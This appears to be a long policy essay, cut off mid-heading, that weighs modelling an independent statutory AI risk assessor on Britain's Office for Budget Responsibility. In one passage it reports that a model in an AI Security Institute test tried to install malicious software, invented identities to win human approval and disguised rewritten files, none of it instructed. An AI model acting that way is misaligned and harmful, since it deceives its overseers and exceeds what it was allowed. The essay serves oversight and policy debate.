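# The Office for Budget Responsibility as a template for independent AI risk assessment

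## The budget watchdog and the AI Security Institute today

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the United Kingdom's official forecaster of the economy and public finances. It is a public body, but ministers do not run it. A 2011 statute protects its leaders and its freedom to publish, and gives it no say over tax or spending. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government team that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities and behaviour. AISI has no statutory basis and sits inside a government department. Whether Britain should put AI risk assessment on the same kind of legal footing as its budget forecasts depends first on how the two bodies work now.

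### Why forecasting left the Treasury

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, produced the forecasts behind each Budget, and the chancellor of the exchequer, the minister in charge, signed them off. Chancellors therefore approved the numbers that everyone else would use to judge their plans. They had a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts, because a forecast of faster growth raises expected tax revenue, which lets a chancellor spend more or tax less without appearing to borrow. The Treasury's forecasts were consistently over-optimistic, according to *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Andy King, who later helped to lead the OBR, has called its forecasting a guard against "politically motivated wishful thinking".

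The Conservative Party promised an independent forecaster in its 2010 manifesto. George Osborne became chancellor that May and within days set up an interim OBR, led by the economist Sir Alan Budd, so that his first Budget in June could use forecasts he had not approved himself. The OBR had no statutory basis until Parliament passed the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 (the 2011 Act).

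The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, sets out the resulting framework in its report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The OBR's core duty is "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". The Budget Responsibility Committee, made up of a chair and two other members, is responsible for carrying it out. The chancellor appoints them, usually for five years, but the Treasury Committee can refuse an appointment or a dismissal. The three members lead about 50 permanent staff and sit on an oversight board with two non-executives. A panel of 26 outside experts comments on research and methods.

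Professor Jonathan Haskel now chairs the OBR; the Treasury Committee consented to his appointment in July 2026. His predecessor, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to the OBR's November forecast, and the two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, ran the office in the meantime.

The 2011 Act contains little detail, so three other documents supplement it. The most important is the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Act requires the Treasury to write. The others are a framework document on governance and a memorandum of understanding with the departments that supply the OBR with data and analysis. The Office for Budget Responsibility explains on its website that these documents give it complete discretion over its methods, judgements, research programme and the content of its publications. But it must take the government's existing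 policies as given, so it may not estimate the cost of an opposition party's alternative or comment on whether a tax rise is a good idea.

The Charter also contains the fiscal rules, which are the government's targets for borrowing and debt. The government chooses these targets, and the OBR judges whether the government's plans are likely to meet them. Successive chancellors have rewritten the rules, and the OBR has then judged their plans against the new version.

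The main rule at present requires the current budget, roughly revenue minus day-to-day spending and excluding investment, to be in surplus in 2029–30. Once 2029–30 becomes the third year of the forecast, the target rolls forward, and the budget must be in balance or surplus from the third year of every later forecast. A second rule requires net debt, measured broadly to include a wide range of public assets and liabilities, to fall as a share of the economy on the same timetable. A third rule caps part of welfare spending. The margin by which the government is forecast to meet a rule is called headroom, and a small change in the forecast can eliminate it.

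### What the OBR publishes in a year

Twice a year the OBR publishes an *Economic and fiscal outlook*, a five-year forecast of the economy and the public finances. One normally accompanies the autumn Budget and the other comes out in spring. The chancellor commissions each with at least ten weeks' notice. While preparing the forecast, OBR staff also scrutinise the government's estimates of what each new measure will cost or raise, including how people might change their behaviour in response. Since 2024 the law has also required an OBR assessment of any "fiscally significant" measure, except temporary emergency action.

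The Charter records the government's intention to use these forecasts as the official ones for the Budget. Many countries have an independent fiscal body, but the Treasury Committee counts only two others, in Belgium and the Netherlands, that produce their government's official fiscal forecasts. Elsewhere, such bodies more often publish an alternative to the official forecasts. A British chancellor can still base policy on different assumptions.

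Once a year the OBR judges whether the government has met, or is likely to meet, its fiscal rules. It did so with every forecast until the Finance Act 2026 amended the 2011 Act. The March 2026 forecast therefore included no formal verdict. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that its staff used the space to cover longer-term sustainability and the uncertainty around the central forecast.

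The OBR publishes two more reports each year. In the *Forecast evaluation report* it checks its past forecasts against what happened. The July 2025 edition found that OBR forecasters had tended to expect too much growth and too little inflation in the years up to 2023–24, and had significantly underestimated that year's borrowing. In the *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* the OBR looks much further ahead, drawing on 50-year projections. The 2025 edition covered pensions, the public sector's balance sheet, and the cost of climate change and of the move to net zero emissions.

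None of this output obliges ministers to act. After publication, the members of the Budget Responsibility Committee explain their judgements to parliamentary committees, and MPs can then raise the matter with the chancellor.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI is younger and much less settled. It grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. That November he announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

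The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The word "security" suggests more concern with hostile people than with the technology. But in *Letter AI Security Institute*, which he placed before Parliament as science secretary, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Much of AISI's work depends on pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before its developer releases it. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* outlines the method. Researchers remove many of the restrictions that the public version of a model would have and set it difficult tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. They then pass the results to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards before release. In one recent test, Anthropic's Mythos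 model reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files so that they looked harmless. Nobody had specifically instructed it to do these things. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

AISI cannot approve or ban a model, or require a developer to give it access to one. Its pre-deployment access comes from voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026 in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and no law obliges a company to sign one or keep to it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe this as reliance on the labs' goodwill. They still think AISI has been highly effective, and point to the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found and the technical specialists it has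 recruited into government for less than private-sector pay.

The institute is well funded by the standards of its field. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says it received £240 million from the government in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised a further £120 million as part of the Budget of 28 October. How this affects the annual budget depends on how long AISI takes to spend the money. The equivalent American agency receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

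AISI spent its early years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and divided DSIT's functions among other departments that month. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AISI's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November, still has an outdated footer that places the institute in DSIT.

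The Cabinet Office now also announces AISI's senior appointments. In September it named Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, as vice-chair and, in the same notice, as security advisor to the government's new AI Taskforce. One of the people who lead the testing of AI models therefore also advises the team that drives the government's AI strategy. This may well be useful to both sides, but it does not keep the institute at a distance from ministers.

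The reorganisation also shows how much protection a statute gives. A government would have to take a bill through Parliament to abolish the OBR, whereas AISI changed departments because a new prime minister had decided to rearrange Whitehall.

### The law in December 2026

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised more than this, committing the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the summer of 2026, Ritchie reminded the incoming prime minister of this commitment in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. At the beginning of December, the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

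The nearest thing to one is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament. It toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would amend it to deal with AI directly. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensure that someone can properly review the serious ones. The government has yet to settle important details, including which organisations would have to report and what counts as an incident. An incident review would also start after something had gone wrong, whereas most of AISI's testing aims to find problems before release.

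Other parliamentarians want to go further. Members of the House of Lords have proposed amendments to the same bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system as a last resort. The government has rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off". In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the human authorities responsible for it. It would also restrict the resources that might go into building one. Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without government support.

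Burnham addressed the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the body of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received the day before from AISI's directors. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They believed that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they remained highly uncertain. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

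He then offered four principles for an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and they might do so from inside the labs, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Finally, AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Liam Byrne, who had asked the question, replied that much of this echoed a report his committee had issued a fortnight earlier.

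The third principle comes closest to a case for a new institution, but it doesn't specify who the experts would be or what right of access they would have. For now, AISI fills the role, at companies' invitation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official account of the day, reports that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a commitment to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The only amendment it mentions is a review of whether the bill's rules should extend to government services. Commentary since then has not identified a new bill either. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, published the same week, presents the G20 summit of November 2027 as the event to watch and expresses doubt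 that Burnham will keep to his timetable.

### A unit, an assessor or a regulator

If Parliament did legislate, it could choose from three basic forms. The first is the current one, a unit inside a department. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers can redirect it, move it or close it. Ministers also have a lot of influence over what it makes public. For example, the AISI directors' letter came out on 30 November because the prime minister had asked for it to be published.

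An assessor examines and reports but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It is independent to the extent that the law, rather than a minister's goodwill, protects its leaders and its reports. The OBR is an assessor. The 2011 Act gives it a right of access to government information, but only for producing its reports, so it can require the Treasury to explain a number but has no power to change a tax rate.

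A regulator has legal powers to set requirements, demand compliance, and restrict or punish. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, can keep a drug off the market. A regulator of frontier AI might be able to keep a model off the market in the same way. AISI lacks this kind of power, and the OBR has never had it in its own field.

Under the proposal modelled on the OBR, Parliament would move the assessment of frontier AI risk from the department to an independent assessor with protected leaders, a legal right to information and the freedom to publish. Ministers and Parliament would still decide how to respond to the findings, just as they decide on taxes and spending after the OBR has reported.

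## Deciding whether AI risk poses the problem the OBR was built to solve

The case for the OBR rests on three premises: that whoever produces an official assessment has a motive to tilt it in a convenient direction, that making the assessor independent removes this motive, and that the people whose decisions matter then believe the assessment. Any of these could be false while the others are true. For example, an independent body might acquire motives of its own, or investors might ignore an honest forecast. More than fifteen years of OBR forecasts provide some evidence on each premise for budgets, though it is weaker than the OBR's supporters tend to imply. There is much less evidence on these premises for AI, and different people have the motive to tilt the assessment.

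### Did chancellors shade their forecasts?

Governments borrow more on average than they should, and they tend to spend the proceeds of temporary booms. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?*, Chote (2024) gives this as the reason more than 50 independent fiscal institutions now exist. Chote, who was the OBR's first full-time chair, allows that ministers may be cynical or may have fooled themselves into thinking that their policies have strengthened the economy. In the second case, even an honest chancellor can produce a biased forecast.

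Chancellors could influence the Treasury's forecasts because they signed them off, although some took more interest in the detail than others. Rab Butler stopped publishing the forecasts in 1951, Selwyn Lloyd resumed publication, Reginald Maudling stopped it again, and Roy Jenkins restarted it in 1968. Chote quotes Sir Alec Cairncross, then head of the Government Economic Service, on why ministers disliked publishing. They worried less about being wrong than about people treating a forecast as the government's plan, which meant ministers could be criticised for what they had failed to do about it.

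Evidence that chancellors used the opportunity is patchier. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission to the Treasury Committee from the Resolution Foundation think tank, reports that observers of Britain's early fiscal rules suspected the Treasury of choosing the result it wanted and then adjusting the forecast to produce it. *Treasury forecasts*, Ward-Proud's study for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, compared the growth that the Treasury forecast at Budgets with the growth that followed, and found that the forecasts tended to be too high.

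Bias in a set of forecasts can be measured by the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other, while accuracy is measured by the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2% growth three years running and the economy grows by 1%, 2% and 3%. The average error is zero, although the forecaster was wrong by a full percentage point twice. Another forecaster who predicts half a point too much every year makes smaller errors on average, but they are all in the same direction.

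In a 2023 working paper, OBR staff calculated both kinds of average for their own 27 forecasts over 13 years and compared them with the Treasury's. The OBR's average miss was larger than the Treasury's at every horizon because of the pandemic, which nobody could have forecast. A minister later told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, that the same paper had found OBR forecasts of GDP and borrowing "typically" more accurate than the Treasury's. Both statements can be true if "typically" discounts a few enormous misses, but neither shows whether the forecasts were shaded.

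Testimony from March 2026, in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), is more directly relevant. Lydia Prieg, chief economist of the New Economics Foundation, said the OBR's forecasts for one to three years ahead had been better than the Treasury's earlier ones, but that the OBR had struggled at four or five years. Ruth Curtice, the Resolution Foundation's chief executive, said the OBR's medium-term forecasts had been too optimistic.

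The OBR has been too optimistic, as the Treasury was before it, which makes it harder to infer a political motive from the Treasury's record. Some of the Treasury's optimism may have been what any forecaster would have felt at the time. The two bodies have never forecast the same years, so their records can't be compared cleanly, and the economy was much calmer in the Treasury's era. Chancellors had a plain motive to influence the forecasts and were long suspected of it, so I would not conclude that they were innocent, but nobody has measured how much of the error came from politics.

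### What independence changed

Chote has elsewhere described the problem the OBR was meant to solve as "overoptimistic forecasts and rule-fiddling". The 2011 Act addressed only the forecasts. Chancellors went on rewriting the rules, and they still want good numbers, but they no longer control the document in which the numbers appear.

The people who now write the official forecast have less to gain from an optimistic one, and they have to defend it in public. The OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) argued that the OBR's leaders impose discipline on themselves by publishing their working in detail, because they make only judgements they are willing to justify. The OBR also checks its past forecasts for persistent bias each year, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

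The forecasts remained optimistic despite all this, for two reasons that have little to do with anyone's motives inside the OBR. One is that the OBR must take government policy as stated. In December 2025, in evidence for the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025), Chote said that ministers keep promising to raise fuel duty in line with inflation in future years and never do. The OBR has to count the promised revenue anyway. A government can therefore still bias an independent forecast by announcing policies it will not carry out. An AI assessor that had to take a developer's promised safeguards at face value would have the same weakness.

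The other reason is that economists tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick, told the Treasury Committee that OBR forecasters had kept expecting British growth to return to its rate before the financial crisis, 2% to 2.5% a year. He thought political economists and economic geographers would have doubted this sooner. Prieg added that responsibility for the official forecast makes the OBR look for very strong evidence before changing its assumptions. Independence created that incentive to be cautious, or at least did not weaken it.

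Ministers also continue to put pressure on the OBR. The Institute for Government describes a fractious relationship between Rachel Reeves, the chancellor in 2025, and the OBR under Richard Hughes, and says the Treasury appeared to treat the forecasting process as "fair game" when briefing journalists before that year's Budget. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* warned policymakers against blaming the OBR for difficult decisions.

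### Do lenders charge less?

Investors who buy government bonds are the audience with the most immediate influence over a chancellor. If they trust the official forecast, they face less uncertainty and may accept a lower interest rate. Curtice and colleagues estimate the saving at £37 billion to £55 billion a year. They cite studies in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent fiscal institution, lower government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average, and they apply that range to Britain's gross government debt of roughly £3.1 trillion.

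The estimate covers the combined effect of fiscal rules and a watchdog. The summary of Curtice and colleagues' submission attributes lower borrowing costs to institutions like the OBR, but the body credits effective rules monitored by such an institution. Andy King, a former member of the Budget Responsibility Committee, told peers that fiscal councils tend to work better alongside rules. A country might get part of the benefit from good rules alone, but rather little from a watchdog with no rules to monitor.

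Selection is a more serious difficulty. Governments choose whether to adopt rules and watchdogs, and the ones that do may already be more careful with money. Lenders would charge a careful government less whether or not it had a watchdog. Comparing the same country before and after the reform removes fixed differences between countries, such as their legal systems, but a new, thriftier government may have brought in the watchdog and cut borrowing in the same year. Many countries also created their institutions just after the financial crisis of 2007–09, when interest rates were moving for many other reasons. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but can't remove them unless something other than a government's own prudence decided which countries got a watchdog. Curtice and colleagues cite work from 2019, 2022 and 2025 for their range, but they don't discuss selection.

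The multiplication also overstates the short-term cost. A government pays the rate it agreed when it sold each bond, so a rise in rates affects the whole debt only as old bonds mature and are replaced. The £37 billion to £55 billion is better read as the eventual annual increase in interest costs from abolishing the OBR than as the increase next year.

British experience can't settle the matter. Curtice and colleagues point to the mini-budget of September 2022, which ministers prepared without the OBR, but that is a single episode with several possible causes. Lord Petitgas, by contrast, asked Chote why investors charge Britain so much more to borrow than other G7 countries if it has such a robust watchdog. Chote replied that he didn't know. He also told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that nobody can observe what would have happened to the national debt had chancellors kept control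 of the forecast.

His own claim for the OBR is more modest and easier to defend. He says outsiders can now see how officials arrive at the numbers and what a chancellor does when those numbers get worse. The same committee concluded, in *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, that the OBR substantially enhances the transparency of fiscal policy. Transparency plausibly also makes borrowing somewhat cheaper, but an argument for copying the model elsewhere should not rely much on the figure of £37 billion to £55 billion.

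### Two conflicts of interest in AI

Before 2010 a single department, the Treasury, had a motive to skew the official forecasts, held the information behind them and wrote them. In frontier AI, the motive, the information and the job of writing the assessment are divided between companies and ministers, which creates two separate conflicts of interest.

A developer that tests its own model earns money by releasing it, so it has an obvious reason to understate the risk, and its staff decide how hard to look for dangerous behaviour and how much to publish. But some critics think developers have a reason to overstate it. In *AI*, Miles Saltiel, a former investment banker, argues that company bosses are exaggerating the danger to bring about regulation that would restrict their competitors, and to impress investors with the power of their products. He regards AI programs as "smart autocomplete",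 which is hard to reconcile with what AISI's researchers saw Mythos do, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that view. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) takes Anthropic's warnings much more seriously and still cautions against letting them become a pretext for entrenching American labs.

The same company can have both incentives. Its executives might talk up the dangers of AI in general while playing down those of the model they are about to launch. This makes developers' statements harder to correct for bias than a chancellor's forecast. Anyone who knew the Treasury leaned towards optimism could mark its growth figures down a little, but a reader of a developer's safety report may not know which way to adjust it.

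As with the Treasury, a motive to shade assessments does not prove that anyone has done so, and AI companies have no long series of forecasts to compare with outcomes. Companies have also disclosed things that embarrassed them. OpenAI has reported several kinds of worrying behaviour by its own models, and a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint noted that the company wanted to report such incidents to the American government. These disclosures are some evidence of candour, although an outsider cannot tell from them how much a company has left out.

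The government's conflict is less direct, because ministers don't sell models, but they do want the investment and growth that AI might bring. In June 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, welcomed an industry forum launched by the chipmaker Nvidia as a "huge vote of confidence" in the UK (City AM, *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*). Demis Hassabis had by then told Starmer's cabinet that AI was a solution for government and not a problem (New Statesman, 2026). Burnham has since invited the AI minister to attend cabinet and set up the AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, welcome as a sign that AI will be central to his government's success. An official finding that a popular model is dangerous would be awkward for ministers who had just encouraged hospitals and businesses to adopt it.

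A critical finding would be more awkward still if the model were American. Burnham reportedly wants Britain to rely less on American technology (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026), but for now it has few alternatives at the frontier. President Trump has called fears about AI risk a hoax. A British minister might reasonably worry about how Washington would receive an official report criticising one of America's most valuable companies, and ask for softer wording or a later date. Ministers might therefore want to alter an AISI finding, and no statute stops them, though this is not evidence that they have ever done so.

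There are pressures in the other direction here too, because a prime minister who hopes to lead an international agreement on AI safety benefits if people take the risks seriously. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that presents itself as a leader on regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Ministers could want a report to be alarming before a summit but reassuring before an investment announcement.

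A statute like the 2011 Act would help with this second conflict. It would stop ministers from choosing the assessor's leaders on their own, rewriting its findings or delaying them until a more convenient time. It would do almost nothing about developers, who would still test their own models, write their own safety reports and control outsiders' access. The OBR could replace the Treasury's forecast because Parliament took that job away from the Treasury, but Parliament could not sensibly take testing away from developers, who need it to build their models.

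An AI assessor would therefore give a second opinion on the developers' work. In that respect, it would be more like the many fiscal institutions abroad that assess their governments' forecasts than like the OBR.

AISI already offers a second opinion, and taxpayers fund it, so it has no commercial stake in the result. Moving it out of the Cabinet Office would not make it more independent of AI companies or remove every motive that could bias its staff. AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of those recruits may hope to go back. A body whose budget depends on public concern about AI also has some reason to keep that concern alive. And if testers and developers have the same training and assumptions, they may overlook the same danger, much as OBR economists shared their profession's belief that growth would recover.

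### Who would have to believe an AI assessor?

A chancellor who resents the OBR still has a reason to keep it, because investors might charge the government more to borrow if it were abolished. Ministers would have no equivalent reason to keep an AI risk assessor. If a British assessor found a model dangerous, investors might sell shares in the developer, but the government's borrowing costs would not change. Ministers would give up control of the findings in return for public confidence and influence abroad. These benefits are real, but they are slower to arrive and much harder to measure than lower borrowing costs.

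Independence from ministers probably matters less to developers than to any other audience. They have their own test results, and they already act on vulnerabilities that AISI finds. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the Mint columnist that there should be a diverse range of evaluators and that AISI would be a good candidate. He evidently did not think it had to leave the government first. To persuade a developer, testers need to be competent and able to reproduce the problem.

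Voters, MPs and foreign governments can't check the work in that way, so they have more reason to care who employs the testers. The columnist argues that public warnings by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, shook confidence in the industry and made the identity of the evaluator "matter immensely". She also objects to developers choosing their own evaluators. Dario Amodei has recommended METR, a Californian research organisation, and she reports questions about its independence. She proposes a government agency with stronger powers, which would settle the doubts about companies but not those about ministers. A foreign government in particular might wonder whether a British agency had gone easy on a company that was about to invest in Britain.

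The best argument for making an AI risk assessor independent by statute is that the public and other governments would trust it more than an evaluator inside a ministry. This is still a prediction, because nobody has compared how much they trust each kind. The OBR could also earn trust more easily, since people can compare its forecasts with what happened a year or two later. An AI assessor's warnings of a rare disaster may never be tested this way.

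### Policy Exchange's Office for Superintelligence

On 9 June 2025 the think tank Policy Exchange published *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), which calls for an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the OBR. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

City AM reports that the office would give expert guidance to public sector bodies and audit how well the government has prepared for AI. The proposal also includes a "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one from each department, responsible for rolling five-year and ten-year strategies. Senior officials would have to take AI training. Neither City AM's account nor Policy Exchange's summary mentions testing models, so the office would apparently examine the government's readiness and leave the assessment of AI systems to others.

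The reasoning also differs from the case for the OBR. De Minckwitz argues that political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures are badly matched to the speed and scale of technological change, and that Britain risks falling behind economically and geopolitically if it does not reform them. William Hague, the former Conservative leader, wrote in the foreword that the argument for embracing AI had been won and that the harder job was to redesign the state around it. Both men worry about slowness, and neither's published summary of the case mentions biased official assessments, which the OBR was meant to prevent.

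There is still a conflict of interest here. A department has an incentive to claim that it is ready for a new technology, and an outside auditor could check. The OBR's right of access would suit this work with little change, because the government holds the relevant information. The guidance role fits the OBR model less well. The OBR never has to judge its own advice because it cannot recommend policy, but an office that told a hospital regulator how to prepare for AI and then audited the regulator's preparations would be judging the results of its own advice.

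The philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed a way to keep these jobs apart. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, he recommended that eight units inside departments manage extreme risks, including those from AI, and that a deputy national security adviser oversee the units. A separate National Extreme Risk Institute would provide independent audit and advice. It too would combine those two roles, but others would manage the risks. Like the Office for Superintelligence, it would mainly check the government.

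Policy Exchange's report had support from both main parties. Its endorsers included Simon Case, a former cabinet secretary, and Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister. De Minckwitz had once been Dowden's chief of staff, according to Policy Exchange's *Ed de Minckwitz*. The most significant endorser in retrospect was Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour MP and now the AI minister. City AM reports that he endorsed the report, but it made many recommendations, so his support does not commit him to this one. His plans in October 2026 were about reporting and reviewing AI incidents. If he returned to the idea, he would have to decide whether the office should inspect Whitehall or the models themselves. To inspect the models, the office would need information that belongs to private companies.

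## Writing the duty and the yardstick

An assessor's duty also limits the information it can demand. The OBR can demand government information only for its main duty, so a narrower duty would have given it less access. Section 4 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* describes that duty, and section 5 governs how the OBR carries it out. An AI bill could borrow much of the structure of these sections, but some of the wording would have odd effects if a drafter just replaced "the public finances" with "frontier AI".

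### What the assessor has to produce

Section 4 begins with a broad duty to report on the sustainability of the public finances, a phrase the Act does not define. It then requires, at a minimum, regular forecasts and reports from the OBR and a yearly verdict on the "fiscal mandate", the Act's name for the main fiscal rule. Each report must explain the main assumptions the OBR made and the main risks it considered.

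The broad duty lets the OBR investigate subjects that Parliament did not list, such as the cost of climate change. The list ensures that the OBR does its routine work even when the results are unwelcome.

An AI version might read: "The assessor must examine and report on the risks that frontier AI models pose to people in the United Kingdom." This would cover foreign models as well as British ones, and harm from a model's own behaviour as well as from criminals who use it. It would exclude damage confined to other countries. Whether it covered job losses would depend on the meaning of "risks", and a drafter would have to do more to define that word than Parliament did for "sustainability". Economists disagree about what makes public finances sustainable, but they mostly start from the same few quantities. HM Treasury (2026) lists several in the current Charter, including net debt, net worth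 and interest costs. AI has no such official list. A bill should therefore name the harms that matter most, perhaps cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and let the assessor add others.

The timetable would have to change too. Two forecasts a year suit a chancellor who holds a Budget every year, but developers release models whenever they are ready. Section 4A, the 2024 rule on fiscally significant measures, is a closer precedent. If the Treasury requests no report on a measure that seems to exceed a threshold, which the Charter sets as a percentage of GDP, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and cost the measure anyway. A similar rule could require an AI assessor to examine any model above a specified level of capability, whether or not anyone had asked, and to report once a year on AI risk in general.

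The requirement to explain assumptions could carry over to AI risk assessment almost unchanged. A success rate on an AI test means little unless readers know the assumptions behind it, including how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how long it could run and whether the testers had removed its safeguards.

### Discretion over methods

Section 5 gives the OBR complete discretion, within limits set elsewhere in the Act. The Treasury can put guidance in the Charter, for example on when forecasts are due, and the OBR must act consistently with it. But the guidance must not cover methods, and the Treasury has to publish any change in draft at least 28 days before laying it before Parliament.

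As prime minister, Keir Starmer objected to how the OBR used this discretion. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* (2025) quotes him complaining to MPs that the OBR had "scored nothing" for changes in behaviour he expected his measures to produce. He could criticise the judgement in public, but he could not put his own number in the forecast.

An AI version might read: "The assessor has complete discretion over which models it examines, how it examines them and what it concludes." The OBR doesn't need discretion over what to examine, because there is only one set of public finances. A better precedent for that part appears later in the same Act. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the audit of government spending, can decide whether to carry out an examination, but must have regard to proposals from the Public Accounts Committee of MPs.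 The proposed wording would let an AI assessor retest an old model, test a model with its safeguards removed or ignore a developer's preferred test. Ministers could not tell it to skip a model or use an easier test.

Legal discretion is worth less when an assessor shares its tools with the bodies it is meant to be independent of. The OBR says on its website that it developed many of its economic models jointly with the Treasury and that both use them. An AI assessor would probably inherit AISI's tests and might need developers' own software to run their models. It would be free to reject these tools, but replacing them all would take years and a lot of money.

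The duty would also have to cover late changes. The foreword to the OBR's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) says that the Treasury altered one measure after the deadline for certifying costings. The OBR had no concerns about the method but could not certify the result, so it used the government's estimate and promised to return to it. A developer might similarly adjust a model in the last days before release, after the assessor had finished testing. The assessor should then be able to publish the results for the version it tested and say that it had not examined the final one.

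### Objective, transparent and impartial

The OBR must also perform its duty "objectively, transparently and impartially". Before the Act passed, the UK government explained this wording in its response to the Treasury Committee, saying that the OBR's forecasts would not be credible unless it was independent and expert and people saw it that way.

An AI bill could use all three words unchanged. Objectivity would mean fixing the method and the pass mark before seeing the results, and reporting failed attempts along with successful ones. For the OBR, impartiality mostly means treating the government and its opponents fairly. An AI assessor would also have to be impartial between companies. It could spend longer on a more capable model, but it could not give a British developer an easier test or be lenient with a company that had given it generous access.

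Transparency is the hardest of the three to transfer. The OBR can publish almost all of its working, and it posts a log of its substantive contact with ministers and their advisers. An AI assessor could easily keep a similar log and extend it to contact with developers. But it could not publish every detail of a successful attack without helping future attackers, so the bill would need an exception for dangerous information.

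### The bar on alternatives

Under the most restrictive part of section 5, the OBR "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". In its 2011 framework document, the UK government defended this rule as protecting the OBR's independence and keeping analysis separate from policymaking. If the OBR could rank rival tax plans, every party would have a reason to fight over who ran it.

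The OBR has a little more room to consider alternative policies than the wording of its duty suggests. Its October forecast shows how much smaller the headroom would be if ministers kept fuel duty frozen, contrary to their stated plans. The OBR has also run 50-year projections with different assumptions about long-term policy. With these calculations, it helps readers judge how fragile the main forecast is without recommending anything.

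An AI version might read, "The assessor must take account of the government's policies on AI but may not assess alternatives to them." The assessor could then report that a model can carry out a particular attack and that no law requires the developer to report such incidents. It could not estimate how many attacks a licensing scheme would prevent, or advise ministers to keep the model off the market. The drawback is that ministers who received an alarming report would have to ask somebody else what to do, and that person might know less about the model.

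The bar should not extend to developers' policies. One of AISI's most useful techniques is to test a model with its safeguards switched off, even though the developer does not plan to release it that way. A bill that required the assessor to take developers' policies as given might outlaw such tests. The assessor should test the safeguards that exist and report separately what would happen if a promised safeguard never arrived, much as the OBR does with fuel duty.

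Advice to developers is a harder case. The assessor should be free to tell them about weaknesses, as AISI does now. But if it also designed the repairs, it would end up judging its own advice, as Policy Exchange's proposed office might. The bill could require the assessor to tell the developer about any weakness it finds and leave the repair to the developer.

### What a 56% chance looks like

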